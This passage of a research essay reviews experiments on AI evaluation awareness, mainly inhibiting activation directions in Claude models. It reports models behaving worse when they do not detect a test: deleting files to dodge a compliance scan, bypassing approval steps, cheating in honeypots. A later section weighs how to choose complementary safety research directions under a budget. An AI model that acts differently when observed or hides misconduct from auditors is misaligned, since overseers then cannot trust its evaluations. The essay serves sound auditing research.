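The researchers then rerun the test while subtracting a multiple of this direction from the activations, so that h becomes h − αv. This kind of steering is called inhibition when it is meant to weaken a concept. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. The researchers compare the rate of misaligned actions with the rates in an unsteered run and in runs that inhibit unrelated directions.

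### Results from Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes inhibition experiments with 14 directions, ten from sparse autoencoders and four from pairs of prompts. The main tests were honeypots, scenarios that appear to give the model a chance to misbehave unnoticed.

| Test | Unsteered runs that mention a test | Misaligned runs, unsteered | Misaligned runs, inhibited |
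|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the honeypots, steering with each of the 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but most directions either raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or did not raise it. Ten random sparse autoencoder features of the same size produced no misaligned actions. One honeypot gave the model an opportunity to delete files before a compliance scan could expose its misconduct. Without steering, the model refused and did not mention a test. When Anthropic inhibited a direction that represents being in a test, the model finished its routine work and then deleted the files.

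The honeypot result is direct, though limited, evidence of complementarity. An auditor who saw only the model's behaviour would have found no misconduct in 100 scenarios, while one who could also inhibit awareness would have found up to eight or nine cases. That maximum comes from the most effective of 14 directions, at a strength Anthropic had tuned to make effects visible, so it probably overstates what a typical direction would reveal. The sabotage result is even weaker evidence, because it comes from one or a few runs out of 50.

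Awareness also explains only part of the model's good behaviour. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests, more than Sonnet 4.5 did even with awareness inhibited. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to inhibition than the final version, and in some honeypot runs it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that later training had improved the model in ways unrelated to awareness. If so, training and access to internals are substitutes here, as T and I are in the audit model.

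In longer conversations with an automated auditor, inhibition again increased concerning behaviour. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic also checked whether awareness affects behaviour without steering. It had the earlier snapshot respond ten times to each of the 100 honeypots and measured the activity of four awareness-related features. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. They therefore explain a little of the natural variation in behaviour.

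Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used a natural-language autoencoder to describe the model's activations during audits. In 7.6% of the model's turns, the descriptions gave evidence that it was aware of being tested, mostly without any mention of a test in what it wrote. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In coding sessions from real use inside the company, the figure for awareness was about 0.3%.

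Anthropic ran the inhibition experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using three directions made from pairs of prompts. The controls came from pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Inhibiting the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. These results support complementarity for tests of misuse, but they give little reason to think that inhibition would improve tests for power-seeking, although a model with no tendency to seek power would produce the same result.

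The evidence is less clear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Researchers inhibited three directions across 200 audit scenarios in which the model was unusually likely to mention a test. Only one direction, built from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, both reduced mentions of a test and clearly increased misconduct. A second increased misconduct without significantly reducing mentions of a test, and the effects of the third were within the range of the five controls. The controls themselves changed misconduct by amounts comparable to or smaller than the first direction did.

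The largest increases were in accepting authorization claims that the model could not verify and in bypassing approval steps. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

The steering strength was 0.1 for Mythos Preview and 0.01 for Mythos 5, on a scale where 1 is the average size of activations in the middle layer. The scenarios and one of the three directions also differed. Because of these differences, the smaller effects in Mythos 5 do not show that awareness had become less important.

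Section 6.6.1 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that compared transcripts from an early snapshot with descriptions of the model's activations. In one long conversation, the model responded well to a user who had become dependent on it, refusing to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The section reports no experiment that inhibited this representation, and the descriptions alone cannot show whether the model would have treated a real user differently.

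The investigator also found cases in which the model apparently recognized a test and took an unauthorized action anyway. A recognized test can therefore still reveal a problem, so c is not always zero. Anthropic mostly selected transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the findings do not show how common either pattern is.

The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical review of their system card, reports that awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, behaviour would change without awareness. The 43% could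 include both tests where awareness prevented misconduct and harmless choices, such as pointing out that a scenario looked artificial. An auditor therefore cannot use it to estimate the difference between d and c.

### Whether steering itself causes the misconduct

Inhibition might increase misconduct for reasons unrelated to awareness. It could impair the model's reasoning, make it more compliant, or weaken a representation of ethical behaviour that overlaps with the one for being in a test. If these side effects change the rate of misconduct by b, the experiment measures

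g·m·(d − c) + b,

and only the first term is information that recognition had hidden from the auditor.

Random controls help to estimate b. For Sonnet 4.5, they produced no misconduct in the honeypots, which is good evidence that not every disturbance of that size would have the same effect. For Mythos 5, some controls had effects large enough that side effects could explain much of the increase.

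Comparison with a random direction cannot rule out side effects specific to the chosen direction. Anthropic cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that steering from testing towards conversation may make a model friendlier and more conversational, and it found similar evidence in some of its own experiments. A friendlier model might comply with more harmful requests even if it still recognized the test. Similarly, the Mythos 5 direction with the clearest effect may represent a way of behaving as well as recognition of a test, because its prompts described agents that behave differently when observed.

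Researchers could also apply the same steering to ordinary deployment tasks, where the model rarely suspects a test. Since g is close to zero there, any increase in misconduct would come mostly from side effects. The tasks would need to offer real opportunities for misconduct, which most coding sessions do not.

The experiments could also underestimate the effect of evaluation awareness. Several internal representations could support a model's recognition that it is being evaluated, so inhibition may remove only part of that recognition. A null result could therefore mean either that the model behaves well in deployment or that it was still aware of the evaluation.

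### Experiments with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by training a model whose behaviour in tests is known to differ from its behaviour elsewhere. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code when it recognized an evaluation but not in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) recounts that steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints. This is stronger evidence than any in the system cards that inhibition can recover deployment behaviour, because the researchers knew what that behaviour should be. However, they had trained both the harmless habit and its trigger into the model, and naturally occurring misconduct might respond differently.

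Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign in its answer when it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning this recognition in its written reasoning. They then compared steering the model with simply telling it that it was not being evaluated. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

| Prompts | No intervention | Statement that it is not an evaluation | Steering towards deployment |
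|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (user conversations) | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Steering removed 96% of the signs on harmful requests but only 9% on exam questions. If these signs are a fair measure of recognition, m was 0.96 for the harmful requests and 0.09 for the exam questions. The earlier assumption of 0.75 could therefore be far too high for tests with conspicuous cues, where auditors would most need inhibition to work.

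The plain statement worked better than steering throughout, and it needs no access to internals. If that held for other models, adding a sentence to the prompt would be an easy substitute for interpretability. But this model had learned to link the sign to its evaluation status, so a direct statement about that status may be unusually effective, and a more suspicious model might not believe it.

Telling a model that it is in a test can also show how recognition affects misconduct. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one line to a honeypot stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If the line made recognition certain and had no other effect, Fable 5.2's cheating rate is about 0.07 when it recognizes the test (c) and at least 0.34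 when it does not (d). If the model already recognized the test in half of the original runs, d would be 0.61. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment and one line, which peralice chose because it had been the most telling change in earlier work. The line might also have discouraged cheating by drawing attention to conduct.

This is still some of the most direct evidence that recognition of a test hides misconduct in a current model. It supports the claim that ordinary honeypots need a complement, but does not show that the complement must read model internals.

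Other studies differ on how much a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behavior. In their literature review, Donnelly and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed the rate of covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The second result is evidence against a large benefit from suppressing awareness in those models, but it does not settle the question for unstated awareness, which may persist after researchers edit the written reasoning.

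### Detecting awareness that a model does not state

An auditor could benefit from detecting a model's awareness that it is being tested, even without suppressing that awareness. In the earlier example with d = 0.90, a pass on a recognized test should leave the probability of misalignment at 10%, while a pass on an unrecognized one should lower it to 1.1%. An auditor who knew which tests the model had recognized could disregard its passes on those tests and write new scenarios to replace them.

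A model's statements are a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues summarize a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. An auditor who relied on spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen. But asking the model afterward may prompt it to notice something it had not noticed before.

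Internal measures may not solve the problem yet. Heidari and colleagues found that a simple probe could separate evaluation prompts from real user conversations in all six open-weight models they tested. But the probe's scores barely correlated with whether a model stated any awareness of being tested, and for most of the models the correlation was no stronger than for a random direction. Steering models towards evaluation made them talk about tests more. This links the representations to what models say, but the study did not measure misconduct, so it only indirectly supports using them in audits.

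The probe may also succeed simply because exam questions and user conversations differ in subject and style, which would let it separate them even if the model has not inferred that it is in a test. Donnelly and colleagues' section sign is a more relevant label because it indicates whether the model treated a particular prompt as an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues used this label to test three kinds of detector: linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce. Each detector's score is how often it ranked a prompt that led to the sign above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. At the most informative position before the answer, the best versions of the three had median scores of 0.661, 0.632 and 0.717, respectively, across four sets of prompts. None was reliable on all four sets.

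This result weakens the case for using current detectors to decide which individual tests to trust. It comes from one specially trained model, whose sign followed cues typical of exam questions much more closely than it followed suspicion about a request's purpose. Detectors might do better on the kind of awareness that matters in a safety audit, but nobody can assume so without a similar check.

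### Realistic tests as a substitute

Developers can also reduce recognition by making tests more realistic. Suppose realism cuts g from 0.80 to 0.40 while d stays at 0.50 and m at 0.75. Realism alone raises the chance of revealing a problem from 0.10 to 0.30, and inhibition alone raises it to 0.40. Using both raises it to 0.45, a gain of 0.35, which is well below the 0.50 total of the separate gains. The two methods are substitutes because inhibition helps only when the model would otherwise recognize the test.

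Making evaluations more realistic leaves the model unchanged, which avoids the side effects of steering. Anthropic called for more realistic evaluations after the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, arguing that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough. Its later work shows some progress: among the audits of Mythos 5, those based on real coding sessions produced the least awareness of being tested. Probes gave these audits about the same scores as real sessions, but follow-up questions and descriptions of activations still clearly distinguished the two.

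Because these measures disagree, a developer who relied on the probes might stop improving realism too early, while one who relied on the other measures would keep working. Reliable internal measurement would complement realistic tests by helping developers find the scenarios that still need work, but the same research could substitute for those tests when auditors use it to suppress awareness.

Some scenarios may remain suspicious however carefully developers build them. Anthropic gives the example of a procurement assistant asked to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. If a deployed model would also suspect a test in that situation, its behaviour in the audit could still be representative, and suppressing its suspicion could make the audit less accurate. If a deployed model would not suspect a test, suppressing the suspicion could reveal something that realistic scenarios cannot. Anthropic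 cannot yet tell which is true because it has no reliable source of comparable high-stakes transcripts from real use.

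## Choosing a set of directions under a budget

Suppose the developer in the last example wants its tests to reveal more problems and has the budget for two of three improvements: suppressing a model's recognition of tests, making tests more realistic, and writing better scenarios. Using the same illustrative numbers, a test currently has a 0.10 probability of revealing a problem.

| Improvements made | Chance that a test reveals the problem |
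|---|---|
| Suppression | 0.40 |
| Realism | 0.30 |
| Better scenarios | 0.18 |
| Suppression and realism | 0.45 |
| Realism and better scenarios | 0.54 |
| Suppression and better scenarios | 0.72 |

A developer who ranked the improvements by their individual gains and took the top two would choose suppression and realism, the worst of the three pairs. Choosing one at a time and recalculating the gains after each choice works better here. After suppression is chosen, better scenarios would add 0.32 and realism only 0.05, so the developer adds better scenarios and gets the best pair.

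Recalculating after each choice does not help in the audit model. A funder with money for two directions picks T first, because it reduces expected risk by 0.0198, and then adds I or U for another 0.0064. The total is 0.0262, while I and U together would give 0.0800. The funder misses this pair because the large gain appears only after I or U has been chosen, and neither reduces risk enough alone to be chosen first. The funder has to compare the expected reduction in risk from each whole set it can afford.

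### When stepwise choice is safe

Computer scientists call stepwise choice the greedy algorithm. Returns diminish when a direction never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. In that case, a greedy choice of a fixed number of items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total, as Bai and Bilmes (2018) recount in *Greed is Still Good*.

To prove this, suppose the best set has k directions. If returns diminish, the gap between the funder's current total and the best total is no larger than the sum of what those k directions would each add now. So at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e. For two directions, the funder gets at least 75% of the best total.

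The first step of this argument fails for complements. Together, I and U would save 0.0800, but their individual gains add up to only 0.0160, so neither has to close half the gap. Stepwise choice gets 33% of the best total in the audit model, and it can do far worse. If the tools and the auditors currently always failed, and T removed only 1% of misaligned models, stepwise choice would save 0.001, while I and U together would save 0.081.

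Bai and Bilmes proved a weaker guarantee for lists that contain complements and no substitutes. Stepwise choice achieves at least a certain fraction of the best total. To find that fraction, divide each direction's value when added first by its value when added last, and take the smallest ratio on the list. Suppose I and U compete with an unrelated project that saves 0.0200. The smallest ratio is 0.0080/0.0720, so the guarantee is 11%. Stepwise choice would actually achieve 35% here, because the guarantee covers the worst case. If any direction is worthless without its partner, the smallest ratio is zero and there is no guarantee. Bai and Bilmes also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee appreciably more in general. This limit matters for long lists, since a funder with three directions can check every set.

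A funder can improve on choosing directions one at a time by considering each direction together with its partners. *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (Feldman and Izsak, 2014) defines an item's partners as the items whose presence could raise its gain. If no item has more than d partners, the paper's method achieves at least 1 − e^(−1/(d+1)) of the best total, which is 63% when d is 0, 39% when d is 1 and 28% when d is 2. In the audit model, I and U are each other's only partner and T has none, so the first step compares T, at 0.0198, with I and U together, at 0.0800, and selects I and U, the best pair.

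Counting partners ignores how strong each partnership is. *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (2018) argues that such a count can overestimate complementarity, for example when every item helps every other. A funder should list a partner only if the interaction is large enough to affect which directions are chosen.

Stepwise choice is worth studying partly because people use it without being told to. In an experiment described in *Simplified approaches for portfolio decision analysis*, participants with a limited budget chose among alternatives that interacted, and some of their choices followed "add-the-best" rules, which build a portfolio by repeatedly adding the best-looking option. Durbach, Algorta and colleagues, in *Fast and frugal heuristics for portfolio decisions with positive project interactions*, found that such rules can compete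 with optimal methods if they take some account of interactions. A grant committee may therefore be able to keep its existing procedure and make a habit of asking, at each step, which other project a proposal needs.

### How engineers choose sets of safety measures

In *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) studied the airlock that keeps contaminated air inside the vault of a Canadian-designed reactor. They searched for the combinations of safety measures that left the least risk at each level of spending. At different budgets, these combinations left considerably less risk than measures ranked and chosen by importance scores.

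A presentation of the method, *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (2017), shows three problems with ranking. The top-ranked event was a valve failure, but two measures could address it and the score did not show which to buy. The next event had only one remedy, and it was so expensive that several cheap measures elsewhere might have reduced the risk more. When the valve failure came up again, the engineers had to ask whether a second measure would work as well alongside the first as it would alone.

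Their solution was to enter the combination as an option of its own, with its own cost and effect.

| Measure for the valve | Cost | Failure probability divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration test | 30 | 10 |
| Sensor | 40 | 100 |
| Both | 60 | 10,000 |

The combination costs 10 less than the two measures bought separately, and cuts the failure probability ten times further than multiplying their effects would suggest. But measured by how much risk they remove, the two are substitutes. The valve fails with probability 0.0001, the sensor alone removes 99% of that risk, and the calibration test can remove at most the remaining 1%. Engineers who describe measures by the factor by which they reduce risk can easily mistake such a pair for complements. An AI developer could make the same mistake with two monitors that each catch nearly everything.

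### A procedure for a longer list

The first step for a research funder is to map each direction to the probabilities it would change, and those probabilities to the safeguards they affect. The map should also include steps that a safeguard needs but nobody has proposed to work on.

The map should distinguish partners that a direction requires from those that only add value through synergy, because a set that includes the direction without a required partner can be ruled out. Direction I does not require U, for example, because I saves 0.0080 without U. *Bounds in Tree-Based Approaches to Generate Project Portfolios* notes that early models of project selection dealt mainly with requirements and with projects that exclude each other.

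Some directions may exclude each other in practice. Dung and Mai note that training from human or AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability-based methods can be combined within current training, but that finding out whether Scientist AI is compatible with them would take substantial research. A set's value can also include methods that developers don't yet use, and Dung and Mai recommend keeping some in reserve. For instance, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers would benefit from having a training method ready that makes this less likely.

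Their table of failure modes is a partial example of scoring AI safety research jointly. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work dedicated to shared failure modes. But the table rates each technique separately against each condition, so it cannot be used to identify a pair like I and U.

The next step is to score the pairs. Twenty directions have 190 pairs and 1,048,576 possible sets, counting the empty one. A computer could evaluate every set in about 32 hours at the speed of the lunar mission analysis, which completed 32,768 runs in about an hour, but experts cannot answer a million questions. If a risk model exists, they should estimate how each direction would change the model's probabilities, then use the model to calculate the interactions.

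The map can also rule out many sets. Borgonovo and Smith show that if two inputs do not interact at any values of the others, no larger interaction can include both. This applies to directions that address separate harms whose expected losses the analyst adds. If 20 directions fall into five clusters of four, each addressing a separate harm, the funder has 30 pairs to score and 75 sets to evaluate. A pair score near zero at present is not enough to rule out larger sets containing that pair, because a third weak step may be hiding the interaction. The analyst should therefore evaluate every complete chain as a whole, and other large sets only where the pair scores are large.

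Suppose the budget is 8 units. T costs 4 and has a 60% chance of success, I costs 6 and has a 40% chance, and U costs 2 and has a 50% chance. If successes are independent, the affordable sets compare as follows.

| Set | Cost | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 0.0119 |
| I | 6 | 0.0032 |
| U | 2 | 0.0040 |
| T and U | 6 | 0.0154 |
| I and U | 8 | 0.0200 |

Ranking by expected gain per unit of cost selects T and then U. The pair I and U is better, but by much less than when success was certain, because both succeed in only 20% of cases. The 20% figure assumes that the two succeed independently. If direction I succeeded only when U did, both would succeed 40% of the time and the pair would be worth 0.0328. If they never succeeded together, it would be worth 0.0072. The pair I and U remains better than the pair T and U as long as the chance that both I and U succeed is above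 about 13%.

Costs can also interact. Two interpretability programmes might compete for the same few researchers, so that running both costs more than twice as much as running one. If the total cost grew with the square of the number of programmes, the third would add five times as much as the first. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) studies choosing items one at a time under costs of this kind.

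Finally, the funder should vary the estimates to see which sets are best. I and U remain the best choice if I's chance of success is above about 29%, or if their interaction is above 0.041 (the assumed value is 0.064). Below those thresholds, the best choice is T and U. Since U is in both sets, the funder can support it now and choose between T and I later.

*RPM* (Mild, Liesiö and Salo, 2005) turns this reasoning into a method for long lists of projects. The method finds every portfolio that could be best given the uncertainty, then computes each project's core index, the share of those portfolios that include it. A funder can accept projects with an index of 1, reject those with an index of 0, and focus its remaining effort on the rest. *Robust Portfolio Modeling with Incomplete Cost Information and Project Interdependencies* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2008) extends the method to interacting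 projects and uncertain costs.

The method can provide useful guidance even when the data don't identify a single best portfolio. In *Optimaaliset riskinalentamisportfoliot vikapuuanalyysissä*, a thesis on reducing risk in fault trees, Losoi (2013) gave probabilities as ranges, which left 97 portfolios of ten components that might be best. The core indices still suggested which components to secure first and which to leave until last.

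### Asking experts about interactions

Where no model can compute an interaction, the funder has to ask people. A question such as "How strongly do these directions complement each other, from one to five?" produces a number that nobody can put into a risk calculation. It is better to ask for the gain from a direction with and without its partner, using concrete frequencies. For I and U, an expert would answer four questions about 100 audits of misaligned models:

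- How many would succeed with today's tools and today's auditors?
- How many with better tools only?
- How many with better audit practice only?
- How many with both?

In the audit model the answers are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent, and the interaction is 64 percentage points, as before. The interviewer can check the answers by asking directly for the gain from adding each direction, first in one order and then in the other. If the two totals differ, the expert has not yet thought through the combination.

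If each answer has an independent error of 5 points, a single gain has an error of about 7 points, and the interaction has an error of 10 points because it combines all four answers. An estimated interaction of 64 points would be much larger than its error, but one of 8 points could easily be noise.

The funder should work out what each expert's estimates imply before combining them. Suppose one expert thinks the improved tools and auditors will each succeed 90% of the time, and another thinks 10%. An audit that needs both would succeed 81% of the time by the first expert's estimates and 1% by the second's, an average of 41%. Averaging the component estimates first gives 50% for each and an audit success rate of only 25%.

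Such judgements may be unreliable. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017) note in *Deciding with Thresholds* that different procedures for eliciting people's utilities give systematically different results. Judgements about interactions may also depend on how the interviewer asks. Tool developers may also be too optimistic about the partner, since some tools in AuditBench supplied good evidence that did not help the agents.

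Funders could measure how reliable these judgements are by asking experts to forecast the success rate in each of the four combinations of a factorial auditing experiment before anyone runs it. On questions that no one can yet test experimentally, funders could then give more weight to the experts who predicted the interaction well.

### Finding out more before choosing

Sometimes the best use of money is to learn whether a partner will succeed. Suppose a funder must choose between T and I, which cost the same and are sure to succeed, while another group's work on U has a 30% chance of success. If the funder doesn't know whether U will succeed, I is the better choice, with an expected gain of 0.0272. If it could find out first, it would choose I if U will succeed, gaining 0.0720, and T if U will fail, gaining 0.0198. Its expected gain would then be 0.0355, so the information is worth about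 0.0083.

This figure, 0.0083, is in the same units as the gains, so a funder can compare it with the cost of a pilot study and the harm from delay. Straub, Betz and colleagues consider this an advantage of information value over other sensitivity measures, which can only rank inputs (*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, 2025). A real pilot would be worth less than 0.0083, because its results would leave some doubt about U.

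Borgonovo and Cillo apply the same idea to the events in a risk model. They consider a decision-maker who accepts a system only if its risk is below a limit L. An event's decision worth measures how much the decision would improve if someone revealed in advance whether the event will occur:

min(R, L) − [q · min(R₁, L) + (1 − q) · min(R₀, L)].

Here R is the present risk, q is the probability of the event, and R₁ and R₀ are the risks if the event does and does not occur. In the formula, refusing the system is as bad as a risk of exactly L.

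Suppose the limit in the audit model is 0.05. The present risk is 0.0990, which is above the limit, so the developer refuses to release. Learning that the tools will give usable evidence lowers the risk only to 0.090, and the developer still refuses. The decision worth of an evidence failure is therefore zero, as is the decision worth of a finding failure. But if the developer learned that both steps of the audit would work, which has a probability of 0.01, the risk would be zero and it could release. The joint decision worth is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

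Borgonovo and Cillo show that a pair's worth always equals the worth of the first event plus the residual worth of the second once the first is known. Here neither event is worth anything alone, so the pair's worth is all residual, whichever event comes first. The amount is small because the present audit rarely works, but scoring each event separately leaves it out completely.

They scored each event individually in a reactor accident model with 48 basic events. When they set the risk limit below the reactor's risk, only one event, the failure of a particular pump, had any decision worth, and the pump would have had to become perfectly reliable to make the design acceptable. They advise that if no event has a positive score, the system needs a redesign. An analyst should compute joint effects before concluding this, because in the audit model neither I nor U alone brings the risk under the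 limit, but both together do.

Decision worth is meant for yes-or-no decisions such as licensing a plant or releasing a model, but Borgonovo and Cillo recommend risk reduction worth for finding the largest possible improvement to an existing system.

### When simple ranking is good enough

Ranking 20 directions takes 20 scores, and it is easy to see why one of them came first. If the directions don't interact and cost the same, funding them from the top of the ranking also gives the best set. Liesio, Kee and Malo (2024), in *Modeling project interactions in multiattribute portfolio*, point out that including interactions takes more of the decision-makers' time and makes the best portfolio harder to compute. *Value of Information in Portfolio Decision Analysis*, which simulated portfolios funded in order of value per unit of cost, suggests that simpler analysis may capture most of the benefit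 in much less time.

Borgonovo and Smith test whether interactions matter by starting with tiny changes to every probability and enlarging them until some event's interactions exceed a tenth of its individual effect. A funder planning smaller changes than that can rank directions one at a time. In the audit model, the two audit failures reach this threshold when research cuts each probability by about 1%, so ranking would be enough for routine maintenance of the audit but not for directions I and U.

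The strongest case for ranking is that relying on spurious interactions can be worse than ignoring interactions altogether. Suppose that none of the 190 pairs interact, and that experts' estimates of each interaction have independent errors of 10 percentage points in audit success. The largest of the 190 estimates would then average about 27 points. In the audit model, this would look like a risk reduction of 0.027, which is more than the entire gain from T. The corresponding errors in 20 single gains are smaller, and the largest would average about 13 points. A funder who searched all the pairs for the largest synergy would therefore mostly be choosing pairs whose interactions had been overestimated.

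Ignoring a real interaction can also lead to a worse choice. Choosing T and I gives up 0.0538 if the interaction between I and U is real, while choosing I and U gives up 0.0102 if it isn't. A funder should therefore back I and U if the interaction has more than about a 16% chance of being real. A pair with a clear mechanism, such as tools that supply evidence and auditors who have to interpret it, could easily exceed that threshold, but a pair picked only for having the highest of 190 scores might not.

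The funder can guard against invented synergies by requiring the dependency map to show a mechanism for each interaction before anyone estimates its size. It can also check whether the choice would stay the same if the interaction were half as large as claimed. In the example with a budget of 8 units, halving the interaction lowers the value of I and U to 0.0136, less than the 0.0154 from T and U, so the choice changes. This is another reason to begin with U and gather evidence before paying for I.

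### When another funder controls the partner

Often no single funder can pay for the whole set. Suppose again that two funders are considering I and U, and that each has another project that would reduce risk by 0.0200. Both want the largest total reduction in risk. If all the work succeeds, the totals are as follows.

| | Second funder supports U | Second funder supports its other project |
|---|---|---|
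| First funder supports I | 0.0800 | 0.0280 |
| First funder supports its other project | 0.0280 | 0.0400 |

If each waits for the other to fund the partner, the total could stay at 0.0400 indefinitely, although supporting the pair would double it.

A public commitment by one funder can end the wait. Once I has funding, the second funder can add 0.0720 by supporting U, compared with 0.0200 from its other project. If the second funder does not follow, the first is left with 0.0280, so moving first is worthwhile when the chance that the second will follow is above about 23%. That chance may be low if the second funder disagrees about the interaction, has already committed its budget or has rules that exclude audit practice.

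The way funders claim credit can make waiting more attractive. If each funder reports the fall in risk that follows its own grant, the first to give can claim 0.0080 and the second 0.0720. If they agree in advance to claim 0.0400 each, the Shapley value for this pair, neither gets more credit by going second.

A conditional grant removes most of the risk of moving first. The first funder promises to support I if somebody commits to U by a certain date, and otherwise spends the money on its other project. If nobody commits to U, the total is still 0.0400, apart from any loss from the delay. Two conditional promises can deadlock if each takes effect only after the other becomes unconditional, so the agreement should make both take effect at the same time.

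Funders also need to agree on who supports what. If both try to complete the pair but choose between I and U independently and at random, they will pick the same direction half the time. The total is then only 0.0080, assuming the duplicate adds nothing. The average over both outcomes is 0.0440, barely more than the 0.0400 they would achieve by ignoring the pair.
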